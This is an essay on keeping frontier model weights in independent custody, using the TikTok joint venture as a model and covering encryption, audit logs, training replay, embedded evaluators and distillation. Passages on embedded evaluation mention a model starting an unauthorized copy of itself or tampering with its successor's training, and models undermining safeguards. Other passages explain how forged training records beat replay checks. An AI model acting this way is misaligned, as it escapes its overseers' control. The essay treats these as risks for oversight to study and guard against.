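A limit that stops the weights from leaving a site mainly hinders training across several sites. Data centres that train one model together must regularly exchange updates, and a full set of updates can be as large as the model, so the limit would block that exchange too. The draft standard therefore confines each weight enclave to one building and requires people to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. The draft concedes that this could make training across distant sites impossible.

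Despite these costs, a limit on outgoing data avoids a weakness that US officials saw in Project Texas, where spying could look like permitted work. A transfer that exceeds the limit is a violation whatever its purpose, so an inspector with a meter can detect it without understanding the data.

### Fingerprints and logs for training data

Encryption and limits on outgoing data can protect training data as well as weights. But much of the training data comes from public sources, so an outsider may care less about who has it than about what the developer trained on. Fingerprints can help establish what was used.

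A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a secure hash function nobody can find a second file that matches the first. A developer can therefore commit to a data set without showing it to anyone, by giving the custodian the fingerprint before training begins.

For large collections, the developer can combine fingerprints in a tree. With four documents, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes the two results into one top fingerprint. To prove that document C was in the collection, the developer gives the inspector the document, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The inspector uses these to recompute the top fingerprint and checks that it matches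 the original. For a billion documents, the proof needs only about 30 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte.

This proves that the data has not changed since the developer handed over the top fingerprint, but not that the developer trained on that data or that it used nothing else. An inspector could test those claims by re-running parts of the training, starting from one checkpoint and using the data recorded for the next stretch. If the record is accurate, the result should match the next checkpoint, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

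The inspector could repeat a random sample of the training run. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer secretly added other data in 50 of them. Checking 10 stretches at random would catch this about 40 percent of the time, and checking 50 would catch it about 92 percent of the time. Repeating 50 stretches would take 5 percent of the original computing, or roughly $10 million for a $200 million run. Because that is expensive for a regulator but modest for the developer, the developer could pay without choosing the inspector. This works only if the inspector can see the data and has enough chips, and if the secret data noticeably changed the weights.

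Access logs record who opened the data and when. To make a log hard to falsify, the system includes in each entry the fingerprint of the previous one. If someone deletes or edits an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. To detect a rewritten log, the custodian only needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the developer cannot reach it.

Such a log proves that nobody altered the record afterwards. It is complete only if all access goes through the system that keeps it, and it records what people did but not why. In TikTok's case, the log could show whether the joint venture's staff ran searches at the request of ByteDance's employees only if it recorded who had asked. Otherwise, those searches would look like ordinary work.

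### How secure are weights today?

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for model weights, each matched to a more capable class of attacker than the last. The report identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs. Level 5 is for developers that are top targets of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attack by such a state as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

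OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 and Faisal summarized. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating's precision, but Anthropic's own account of its security is not much more favorable. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's current tier of weight protection, ASL-3, which it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This tier aims to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not state programs that specifically target the company.

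Anthropic lists ten controls for its weights. Besides the second approvals and limits on outgoing data, they include a list of permitted software for staff computers, physical security keys for logging in, and a rule that privileged staff log in again every hour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, points out that Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten. It also reports Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can yet stop state attackers who use novel methods.

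An incident described in the blog shows the difference between using a model and possessing it. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They never got the weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had taken a copy.

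The developers' plans go further than their current defences. Anthropic aims to substantially harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not focused on physical security to match. Its policy document calls such plans public goals and "not hard commitments". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* concentrates on containing and monitoring what models do.

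A custodian would need protection against a group that these ratings treat as secondary. Anthropic's current tier is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Many of the engineers whom a custodian would have to keep out fit that definition. They know the systems better than a foreign spy would, and if their managers have approved the copying, requiring a second employee's approval would not stop them.

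Even the level 5 draft only partly solves this problem. It would hinder a lone employee by requiring two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and using hardware to limit what leaves them. But it lets the developer's own chief security officer certify that the building meets the standard, and it lists as an open question whether such self-certification means much.

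## What would the TikTok division of roles look like for a frontier model?

Locks and logs keep a model out of its developer's control only if other people hold the keys and read the logs. The TikTok deal gives those jobs to a new operating company and to Oracle. But Oracle both hosts the service and helps inspect it, which is one of the deal's weak points, so a version for a frontier model would do better with four parties:

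- The developer keeps the intellectual property, goes on building models and owns about a fifth of the operating company.
- The operating company, which outside investors control, licenses the model and decides who may use it and for what.
- The custodian holds the weights, the training data and the keys, in rooms that it guards.
- The inspector can examine anything the other three do, publish what it finds, and suspend any use of the model for up to 30 days.

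The custodian checks that an order has the approvals that published rules require, and refuses it if one is missing. It does not judge whether the model is safe. The inspector has no key, because inspectors who had to approve every use would share the blame when one went wrong, and so would have a motive not to look too closely.

| Role | TikTok | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the intellectual property | ByteDance, with 19.9 percent of the joint venture | Developer, with about 20 percent of the operating company |
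| Decides how the asset is used | Joint venture for the feed; ByteDance for advertising and the shop | Operating company, for every use, including the developer's own |
| Holds the asset | Oracle | Custodian, with no shares in the operating company |
| Inspects | Joint venture, with Oracle's help | Inspector, with no shares in the others and no other business with them |
| Improves the asset | Disputed | Developer's engineers, on machines the custodian controls |

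The last row differs most from the TikTok arrangement. Congress wanted ByteDance's engineers to stop working on the US recommender. A frontier developer's engineers are the people most able to build the next model and repair the current one, so shutting them out would destroy much of the value of what the custodian was guarding. A better rule than a ban on any operational relationship would therefore let the developer work on the weights but require someone else's consent before it uses, changes or removes them.

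### Three strengths of custody

How much the developer gives up depends on what it keeps after handing over the weights. Suppose the operating company withdraws a model because criminals have used it to help them break into hospitals, and the developer thinks this is an overreaction.

If the custodian has only a deposited copy of the weights, the developer can ignore the custodian's decisions and run its own copy. A deposit is still useful if the developer goes out of business or cuts off its customers, because the custodian can then keep the model running. It also gives inspectors a fixed version to test.

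If the custodian holds a second key, the developer may keep the encrypted weights on its own disks, but its servers cannot open them unless the custodian agrees. After the withdrawal, the custodian refuses the next request, and the model stops when the servers restart. Because a running server holds unlocked weights, the developer could bypass the key unless the custodian also controlled the machines, or at least the room they are in.

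Under exclusive custody, the developer has no usable copy of the model, so the withdrawal takes effect as soon as the custodian switches off its machines. But a developer that has already trained a model on its own servers could have copied it at any time, so exclusive custody is most credible when it begins before training. The four-party design uses this strongest form. The developer may own the chips and pay for the electricity, but the custodian controls physical access, the network and the keys.

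### Models that already run elsewhere

Developers already let other organizations hold their weights, as Anthropic does when it supplies Claude through other companies' clouds. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff run, and the model's developer cannot enter those accounts or see customers' questions and answers.

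A cloud company can prevent a developer from accessing a copy of the developer's own model. The developer accepts this because customers want privacy. It loses little, since it still has the original and can decide whether to supply the next version.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories went further by arranging to run a model on their own supercomputer. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). OpenAI planned the installation with Microsoft, and researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories were to share the model. Venado then moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August it was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time, for national security research.

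Because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, OpenAI could not update the model, switch it off or read the scientists' questions from its own offices. It kept its own copies of o3, which it was then selling to the public. The contract does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can demand the weights back.

Both arrangements involve deposited copies of finished models. They are good evidence that a finished model can run without its developer present, but nobody tried to keep the developer from using its own model in either case. A finished model is also much easier to hand over than one still in training.

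### Six events in the life of a model

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding who must agree to what, and how quickly.

| Event | Who must consent | What the developer can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Operating company approves the plan; custodian unlocks the data and any starting weights | Write the code, design the run and try ideas on small models |
| Safety test | Nobody, if the inspector asks for the test | Run its own tests within limits set in advance |
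| Customer deployment | Operating company decides; custodian unlocks the model once the inspector has had time to report | Object, in public if necessary |
| Model update | Operating company; for large changes, the inspector tests first | Prepare an update, but not install it |
| Security breach | Custodian can stop the model alone; operating company and inspector must agree to restart it | Cancel its own employees' logins |
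| Dispute or bankruptcy | A court or arbitrator, before anyone moves the weights | Sue, stop supplying updates or sell its shares |

Consent to a training run has to cover the whole run, because hardware faults often interrupt large runs. If a run stopped every three hours and each restart waited half an hour for a person to approve it, the run would lose a seventh of its time. The custodian's system could instead release the keys automatically whenever the servers prove, by attestation, that they have loaded the approved program. People would have to approve the run again only if the developer wanted to change something important, such as the data or the size of the run.

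During the training run, researchers could watch the measurements and question the model, but could not take the weights out of the building. The arrangement would not stop the developer from training a separate model elsewhere if it had enough chips. ByteDance can similarly keep improving its recommender for the rest of the world.

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is still using a model internally. A model might start an unauthorized copy of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. The inspector should therefore be able to demand a checkpoint from any stage of training and test it without telling the developer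 which one.

Inspectors may need more than the weights to test a model fairly. Companies increasingly use models as agents, inside a "harness" of software that lets the models carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that a weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The custodian would need to hold the harness too, or inspectors could approve a model that behaves quite differently in use.

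Apollo's warning is also a reason to count the developer's internal use of the model as deployment. If only sales to customers needed consent, the developer could set thousands of copies to work on its own research without anyone else's approval. The design therefore treats the developer's staff as customers, so the operating company must approve their use of the model.

The operating company might not refuse anyone, because its investors earn nothing from a model that goes unused. The profit motive was supposed to keep TikTok's new owners honest, but when the fear is that a developer racing its rivals will be reckless, the same motive could make the operating company reckless too. This is the main reason to give the inspector the power to suspend, though 30 days may not be enough.

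Updates would cause the most daily friction. An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line, but fine-tuning can shift every weight in a model slightly, and nobody can tell what such a change does by reading the weights. Inspectors would have to test how the new version behaves. If a full test takes ten days and the developer produces a version every week, a single team will fall further behind with each version.

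A quicker test for small updates would help, but it could miss an increase in harmful answers that builds up over many updates. Suppose the test passes any version that gives at most 5 percent more harmful answers than the one before it. After 20 updates that all passed, the rate could be about 2.7 times what it was at the start (1.05²⁰). Comparing each version with the last fully tested one would limit the total increase since that test to 5 percent.

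Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour substantially without altering its weights, by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Similarly, an engineer could reorder TikTok's feed by changing how much a video's shares count towards its ranking. The custodian should keep a fingerprint of the chatbot's instructions along with the weights, so that inspectors can tell when someone has edited the instructions.

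In a breach, the custodian should be able to shut everything down at once and explain afterwards, because waiting for three signatures could give a thief time to finish the theft. The inspector needs a direct feed of the access logs, because the breach may be the custodian's own fault and the custodian would then be tempted to keep quiet. The developer might offer to take the weights back for safekeeping during the emergency. Accepting would permanently end exclusive custody, since nobody could be sure afterwards that the developer had returned every copy.

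The simplest rule for a dispute is that the approved version keeps running, and no party may change or move it until an arbitrator decides. Bankruptcy is harder to plan for. Software buyers often protect themselves through escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company that releases it to the buyer if the supplier fails. US law also usually lets a licensee keep its existing rights if the trustee of a bankrupt company abandons a licence to its patents, copyrights or trade secrets, as long as the licensee keeps paying royalties.

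Weights probably qualify as trade secrets, so if the developer went bankrupt, the operating company could go on selling the model it already had, but the bankruptcy trustee would not have to supply improvements. The trustee could also try to sell the developer's rights to the highest bidder. The contracts would therefore have to make the custody terms bind any buyer, and a judge might not enforce every part of them. If the custodian went bankrupt, a successor named in advance could take over its keys and building.

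### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Of the four roles, the inspector's has the closest precedent. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have worked inside Anthropic with company equipment and much the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but the company can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information and decides what counts as such, as EconoTimes reported.

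Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for an evaluator, which should own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Oracle would meet neither condition, because it is a shareholder in the joint venture and one of its main suppliers.

The limits of the arrangement became clear within weeks. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

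A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company's worry is reasonable, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But a regulator, or a parliamentary committee in closed session, could read the full report without publishing it. Under the four-party design, someone other than the developer should also decide what to redact.

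OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workspace on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. The four groups' terms differ, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own in unusual detail. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the main conditions are:

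- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can report whether they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
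- Disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which also receives the unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction, because it covers the stage where Apollo expects some of the worst risks. Transluce can report such risks to the foundation's committee, but the public would have to rely on that committee to act.

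Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a program in which Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their safeguards. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but argued that the program fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

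Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to interview staff, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

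A more basic objection is that the developer can revoke any authority the inspector has. Gyges (2026) made this argument about Anthropic and METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before METR's staff moved in. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Better conflict-of-interest rules could address those ties, but the lack of authority is harder to fix while the developer owns everything the inspectors look at, because it can end the arrangement by cancelling their logins. In the four-party design, the custodian holds the logs and checkpoints, so the developer could not shut the inspector out by itself.

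How to pay the inspectors is also unsettled. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no established system exists for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. However, an evaluator that invests alongside the company it evaluates has some interest in staying on good terms with it. The operating company could instead pay a fixed percentage of its revenue into a fund that it does not manage, so that the inspector would not lose income for writing a harsh report. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

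### What defence contractors already do

The United States had ways to separate foreign owners from parts of their companies long before the TikTok joint venture. When a foreign company buys an American defence contractor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has to keep the new owner away from classified work. The eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines FOCI as a foreign interest's power over a contractor's decisions in ways that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. That power can come from contracts as well as shares. By that standard, officials would have to examine ByteDance's licence as closely as its 19.9 percent stake.

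DCSA has five standard remedies, which Corporate Compliance Insights ranks from least to most intrusive: a board resolution, a security control agreement, a special security agreement, a voting trust and a proxy agreement. According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, a security control agreement applies when the foreign owner can appoint a director but does not effectively control the company, and the agreement sets no limits on access to classified information. Judged only on shares and board seats, the TikTok joint venture would belong at this fairly mild level.

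The three stronger instruments are better candidates for a frontier model:

| Instrument | What the owner loses | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Special security agreement | Access to classified information | Ownership, seats on the board and a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | Day-to-day management and most ownership rights | Legal title and the financial interest |
| Voting trust | The same, plus legal title | The financial interest |

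Under a proxy agreement or a voting trust, three US citizens with security clearances run the company in the owner's place, as the National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference* explains. Unlike a proxy agreement, a voting trust also transfers legal title in the company to the trustees, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

A special security agreement leaves the foreign owner on the board but adds outside directors. According to the consultancy ISI Defense, these directors must be "completely disinterested", with no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or its owner. The company must also have a permanent security committee. The joint venture has a similar committee, but one member works for MGX, a shareholder, and would probably not qualify as disinterested.

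A proxy agreement would suit the custodian better than a joint venture. The developer would move its weights, training data and secure machines into a subsidiary, which three approved outsiders would run. Because this requires no sale, nobody would have to find investors rich enough to buy into a frontier developer, explain a low sale price, or answer suspicions that a government had picked its friends as buyers. The developer would keep the income, which should reduce its resistance, and the parties could undo the arrangement if the danger passed.

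The developer would still own the custodian, though, and could cut off its funding. DCSA guards against this by requiring a company under a proxy agreement to be a viable business, with finances independent of its foreign investor. A custodian would struggle to meet that condition unless it served several developers or its only customer paid years in advance. A voting trust might offer more protection if the developer went bankrupt, since the developer's creditors could probably claim the custodian's income but not the trustees' votes.

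Neither instrument settles how the developer's own engineers would get access to the weights. A defence contractor under a proxy agreement normally employs its own engineers, so the foreign owner doesn't need access. A frontier developer's researchers would need it every day, under rules closer to those of a special security agreement, which lets the owner take part in the business but keeps it away from specified secrets. The best fit is probably a proxy agreement for the company that holds the weights, combined with restricted access for the people who improve them.

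These instruments apply only to foreign owners, so an American developer would have to accept them voluntarily or under a new law. But they carry a penalty that the TikTok deal lacks. A contractor that fails to limit its foreign owner's influence can lose its security clearance, and therefore its classified work, while the rest of its business continues. Similarly, a frontier developer's custodian could refuse to unlock the next training run but leave the current model in service.

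## What can custody achieve when weights can be copied?

ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm instead of selling it, so it presumably still has a full copy, which it can use for TikTok in the rest of the world. The joint venture can still work despite that copy. To influence American viewers covertly, someone has to choose what appears in the app they use, and to choose well, the recommender needs fresh records of what they watch. A copy in Beijing provides neither access to that audience nor those records, so most of the danger depends on who controls the US app, its servers and its data.

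A frontier model does not depend on any one app or audience. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips, possibly a single eight-chip server, can use the model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, even if the hospital has never dealt with the developer. A custodian can therefore limit how the model is used only if no one else has a copy. If the developer secretly keeps one, the custodian controls only what people do with its own copy.

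TikTok's user data is more like model weights than the app's algorithm is, because a copy of a federal employee's contact list is as useful to a spy as the original.

Custody still has some value even if the custodian doesn't hold the only copy. A developer with a hidden copy of a withdrawn model could hardly advertise it to customers, so the custodian's refusal would end most open use. The developer could still use it for its own research, which outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

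### Proving that no other copy exists

An inspector can prove that a copy of the weights exists by finding it, but can't prove that no other copy exists without ruling out every place where one could be, including places nobody has mentioned.

Suppose a model has passed through 50 sites, such as data centres, test laboratories and the developer's offices. Inspectors search each site and certify it as clean, and each certificate has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 sites are clean is

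0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

There is then a 39 percent chance that at least one copy remains, although every inspection was very reliable. The result depends heavily on the number of sites:

| Sites | Chance that all are clean, at 99 percent per site | At 99.9 percent per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

The 61 percent figure assumes that the sites are independent, and the true chance may be higher or lower. If the developer is honest, the sites probably share the same good habits, and the chance is higher. If the developer is dishonest, it will hide a copy where it expects the weakest search, and the chance is lower. The calculation also covers only declared sites. If there is a 10 percent chance that the developer kept a copy at an undeclared site, the 61 percent falls to about 54 percent.

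A secret copy is hard to hide when many employees know about it. If 20 employees know, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 64 percent. Rewards and legal protection for employees who come forward might therefore be as useful as another round of searches, but they would do little to expose a copy that only one engineer knows about.

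### Proof of deletion

Computer scientists have studied the smaller problem of proving that one device has wiped its memory. In the simplest version, an inspector fills the device with random data and then requests pieces chosen at random. If a 2-terabyte drive can return any part of 2 terabytes of new random data, it has no room left for a model.

A dishonest device could pass by getting another machine to store the data and supply the answers, so most early methods required the inspector to isolate the device during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three methods that work without isolation, provided that the device's connection to any outside machine is relatively slow. The main limit remains that the test shows only what is on the device at the time of the test, not whether someone copied the model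 to another drive the day before.

Deleting training data is harder in another way, because a model has already learned from it. If a developer lost the right to its customers' usage logs, it might have to remove the logs' effects from every model it was allowed to keep, a process called unlearning. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, describes a method in which auditors examine a record of the training steps. But the model's owner has full access to that record and can alter individual steps without retraining the model. A custodian could fix this weakness by keeping the record in the owner's place.

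Cryptographic proofs of unlearning are harder to fake, but they establish only that the developer carried out the prescribed procedure, as *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out. The model may still retain the data, and someone may have another copy of it.

### Checking which models a developer has trained

An inspector who cannot search everywhere can at least try to establish which models the developer trained, and on what data. One way is to rerun samples of the training from saved checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early version in which the inspector would receive only fingerprints of the weights and data. A computer cluster that the inspector trusted would check the originals, so the developer would not have to reveal them to the inspector.

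Most of this research still relies on replay, but developers can cheat. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts replay to scientific research, reports that other researchers have shown how to forge training records that pass the check, and that forging them takes fewer resources than honest training.

Chips round numbers differently, so an inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, which makes cheating easier. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the mismatches by fixing the order of every operation. Anyone can then replay a step of the training on ordinary hardware and should get exactly the same bits. Replaying the whole run would be too much for one machine, so many auditors each check some of the steps.

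Liu and Sharma (*Training Witnesses*, 2026) made checking less work by combining quick tests of the model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the training run. An inspector can also ask whether the developer trained on a particular piece of data. The method added little work for the developer in tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 500 times larger than the largest of these, so how much work the method would add at the frontier is uncertain. Full cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but according to *OVIG* (2026), they still take too much computation and are too hard to use for routine training of large models.

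All of these methods check runs that the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would have to look for the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining suppliers' records, taking infrared images from satellites and inspecting data centres for hidden rooms during construction. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so these searches have a fair chance of detecting it.

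They would be less effective if a developer spread the work over many small data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns of this, and adds that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model requires. It considers limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could run models but not be combined to train large ones. Such a limit might stop a developer from rebuilding a model, but not stop anyone from running a stolen copy.

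### Rebuilding a model from knowledge

Even if a custodian held the only copy of a model, the developer could build an equally capable one within a year, because the people who made the original remember much of what worked. Competitors can also learn from those people or from the product.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives two examples of how quickly others can catch up with a new AI model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

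According to the essay, imitation probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Even a company that learned the whole recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would improve in the meantime. Most imitators also have to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

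A developer that has handed over its weights is much better placed to recreate the model than these imitators. It already knows how to train the model, so it can skip most of the experiments, and it may still have enough chips to do so again. Without some control over those chips, exclusive custody of the finished model may therefore delay the developer by little more than one training run. Banning former staff from similar work would lengthen the delay, but the ban would be hard to enforce and unfair to people who had done nothing wrong.

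### Distillation

People who don't know how a model was trained can still distill it by training another model on its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on the reasoning of three commercial models. Llama-3.2-3B originally solved less than 1 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to about 3 percent, and training on the commercial models' reasoning raised it to between 52 and 55 percent.

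The gains were much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Questions and answers alone raised the score from 1 to 11 percent, and adding the reasoning raised it only to between 12 and 16 percent. The student's starting abilities and training data also matter. Epoch AI's essay cites a model half the size that scored 84 percent on MATH after learning from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But on a test of graduate-level science, it scored only 34 percent, compared with 62 percent for a larger student with 32 billion parameters and 72 percent for R1 itself.

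The essay estimates, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broadly capable model several-fold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many answers its trainers can collect and partly on their computing power. A custodian can restrict the number of answers but has no control over the trainers' computing power.

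Distillation also gets around the limits on outgoing data that protect weights from theft. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. At 4 bytes each, these tokens take up 16 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. They leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers, so a meter on the connection would show nothing unusual. To detect distillation, the custodian would have to watch who was asking and what they asked for.

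### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Reports of the largest distillation campaigns come from the companies whose models were targeted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of illicit distillation through networks of fake accounts and resellers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

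US agencies broadly support the accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy. It stated that distillation had saved them time and money, and that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

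China's Ministry of Commerce had already called such claims baseless on 27 July and said that many American companies distill Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). But on 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

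Large-scale distillation quite likely took place, since Anthropic's account is detailed and the US agencies reached a similar conclusion. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much they helped. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank's report from October 2026, cautions that the counts are allegations from the model providers and that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. Claude Fable 5's answers could probably have shaped only the last stages of Kimi K3's training, because Fable had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3 in July.

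*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the AI newsletter Interconnects in February 2026, argued that distillation helps with some skills much more than others and was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' success. The best models now learn largely by trial and error, and a developer has to generate those trials with its own model on its own chips. The newsletter also dismissed the 150,000 exchanges then attributed to DeepSeek as too few to matter much. That point no longer holds, because Anthropic later counted more than 12 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. The argument about trial and error still does, and it suggests that restricting access to chips would do more than restricting access to models' answers.

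Restricting access seems to discourage distillers. Anthropic observed no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. It also reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to distill Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which it thought had weaker protection. A custodian for one developer might therefore only divert distillers to another developer's models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects grey markets to adjust to any restriction short of an outright ban.

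Safeguards do not survive distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's answers. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when those answers contain little about those subjects. An inspector who approved the original model would have learned little about how safe the distilled one was.

### How long does a lead last?

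Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long an ability stays exclusive. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a public proprietary model had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, but because another 29 days had passed, it was 93 days behind. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

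Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security.

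| Source | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, leading model on 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
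| Barry | Hacking and computer security | 6–7 months |

The longer gap on private benchmarks is probably the better guide to real use, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

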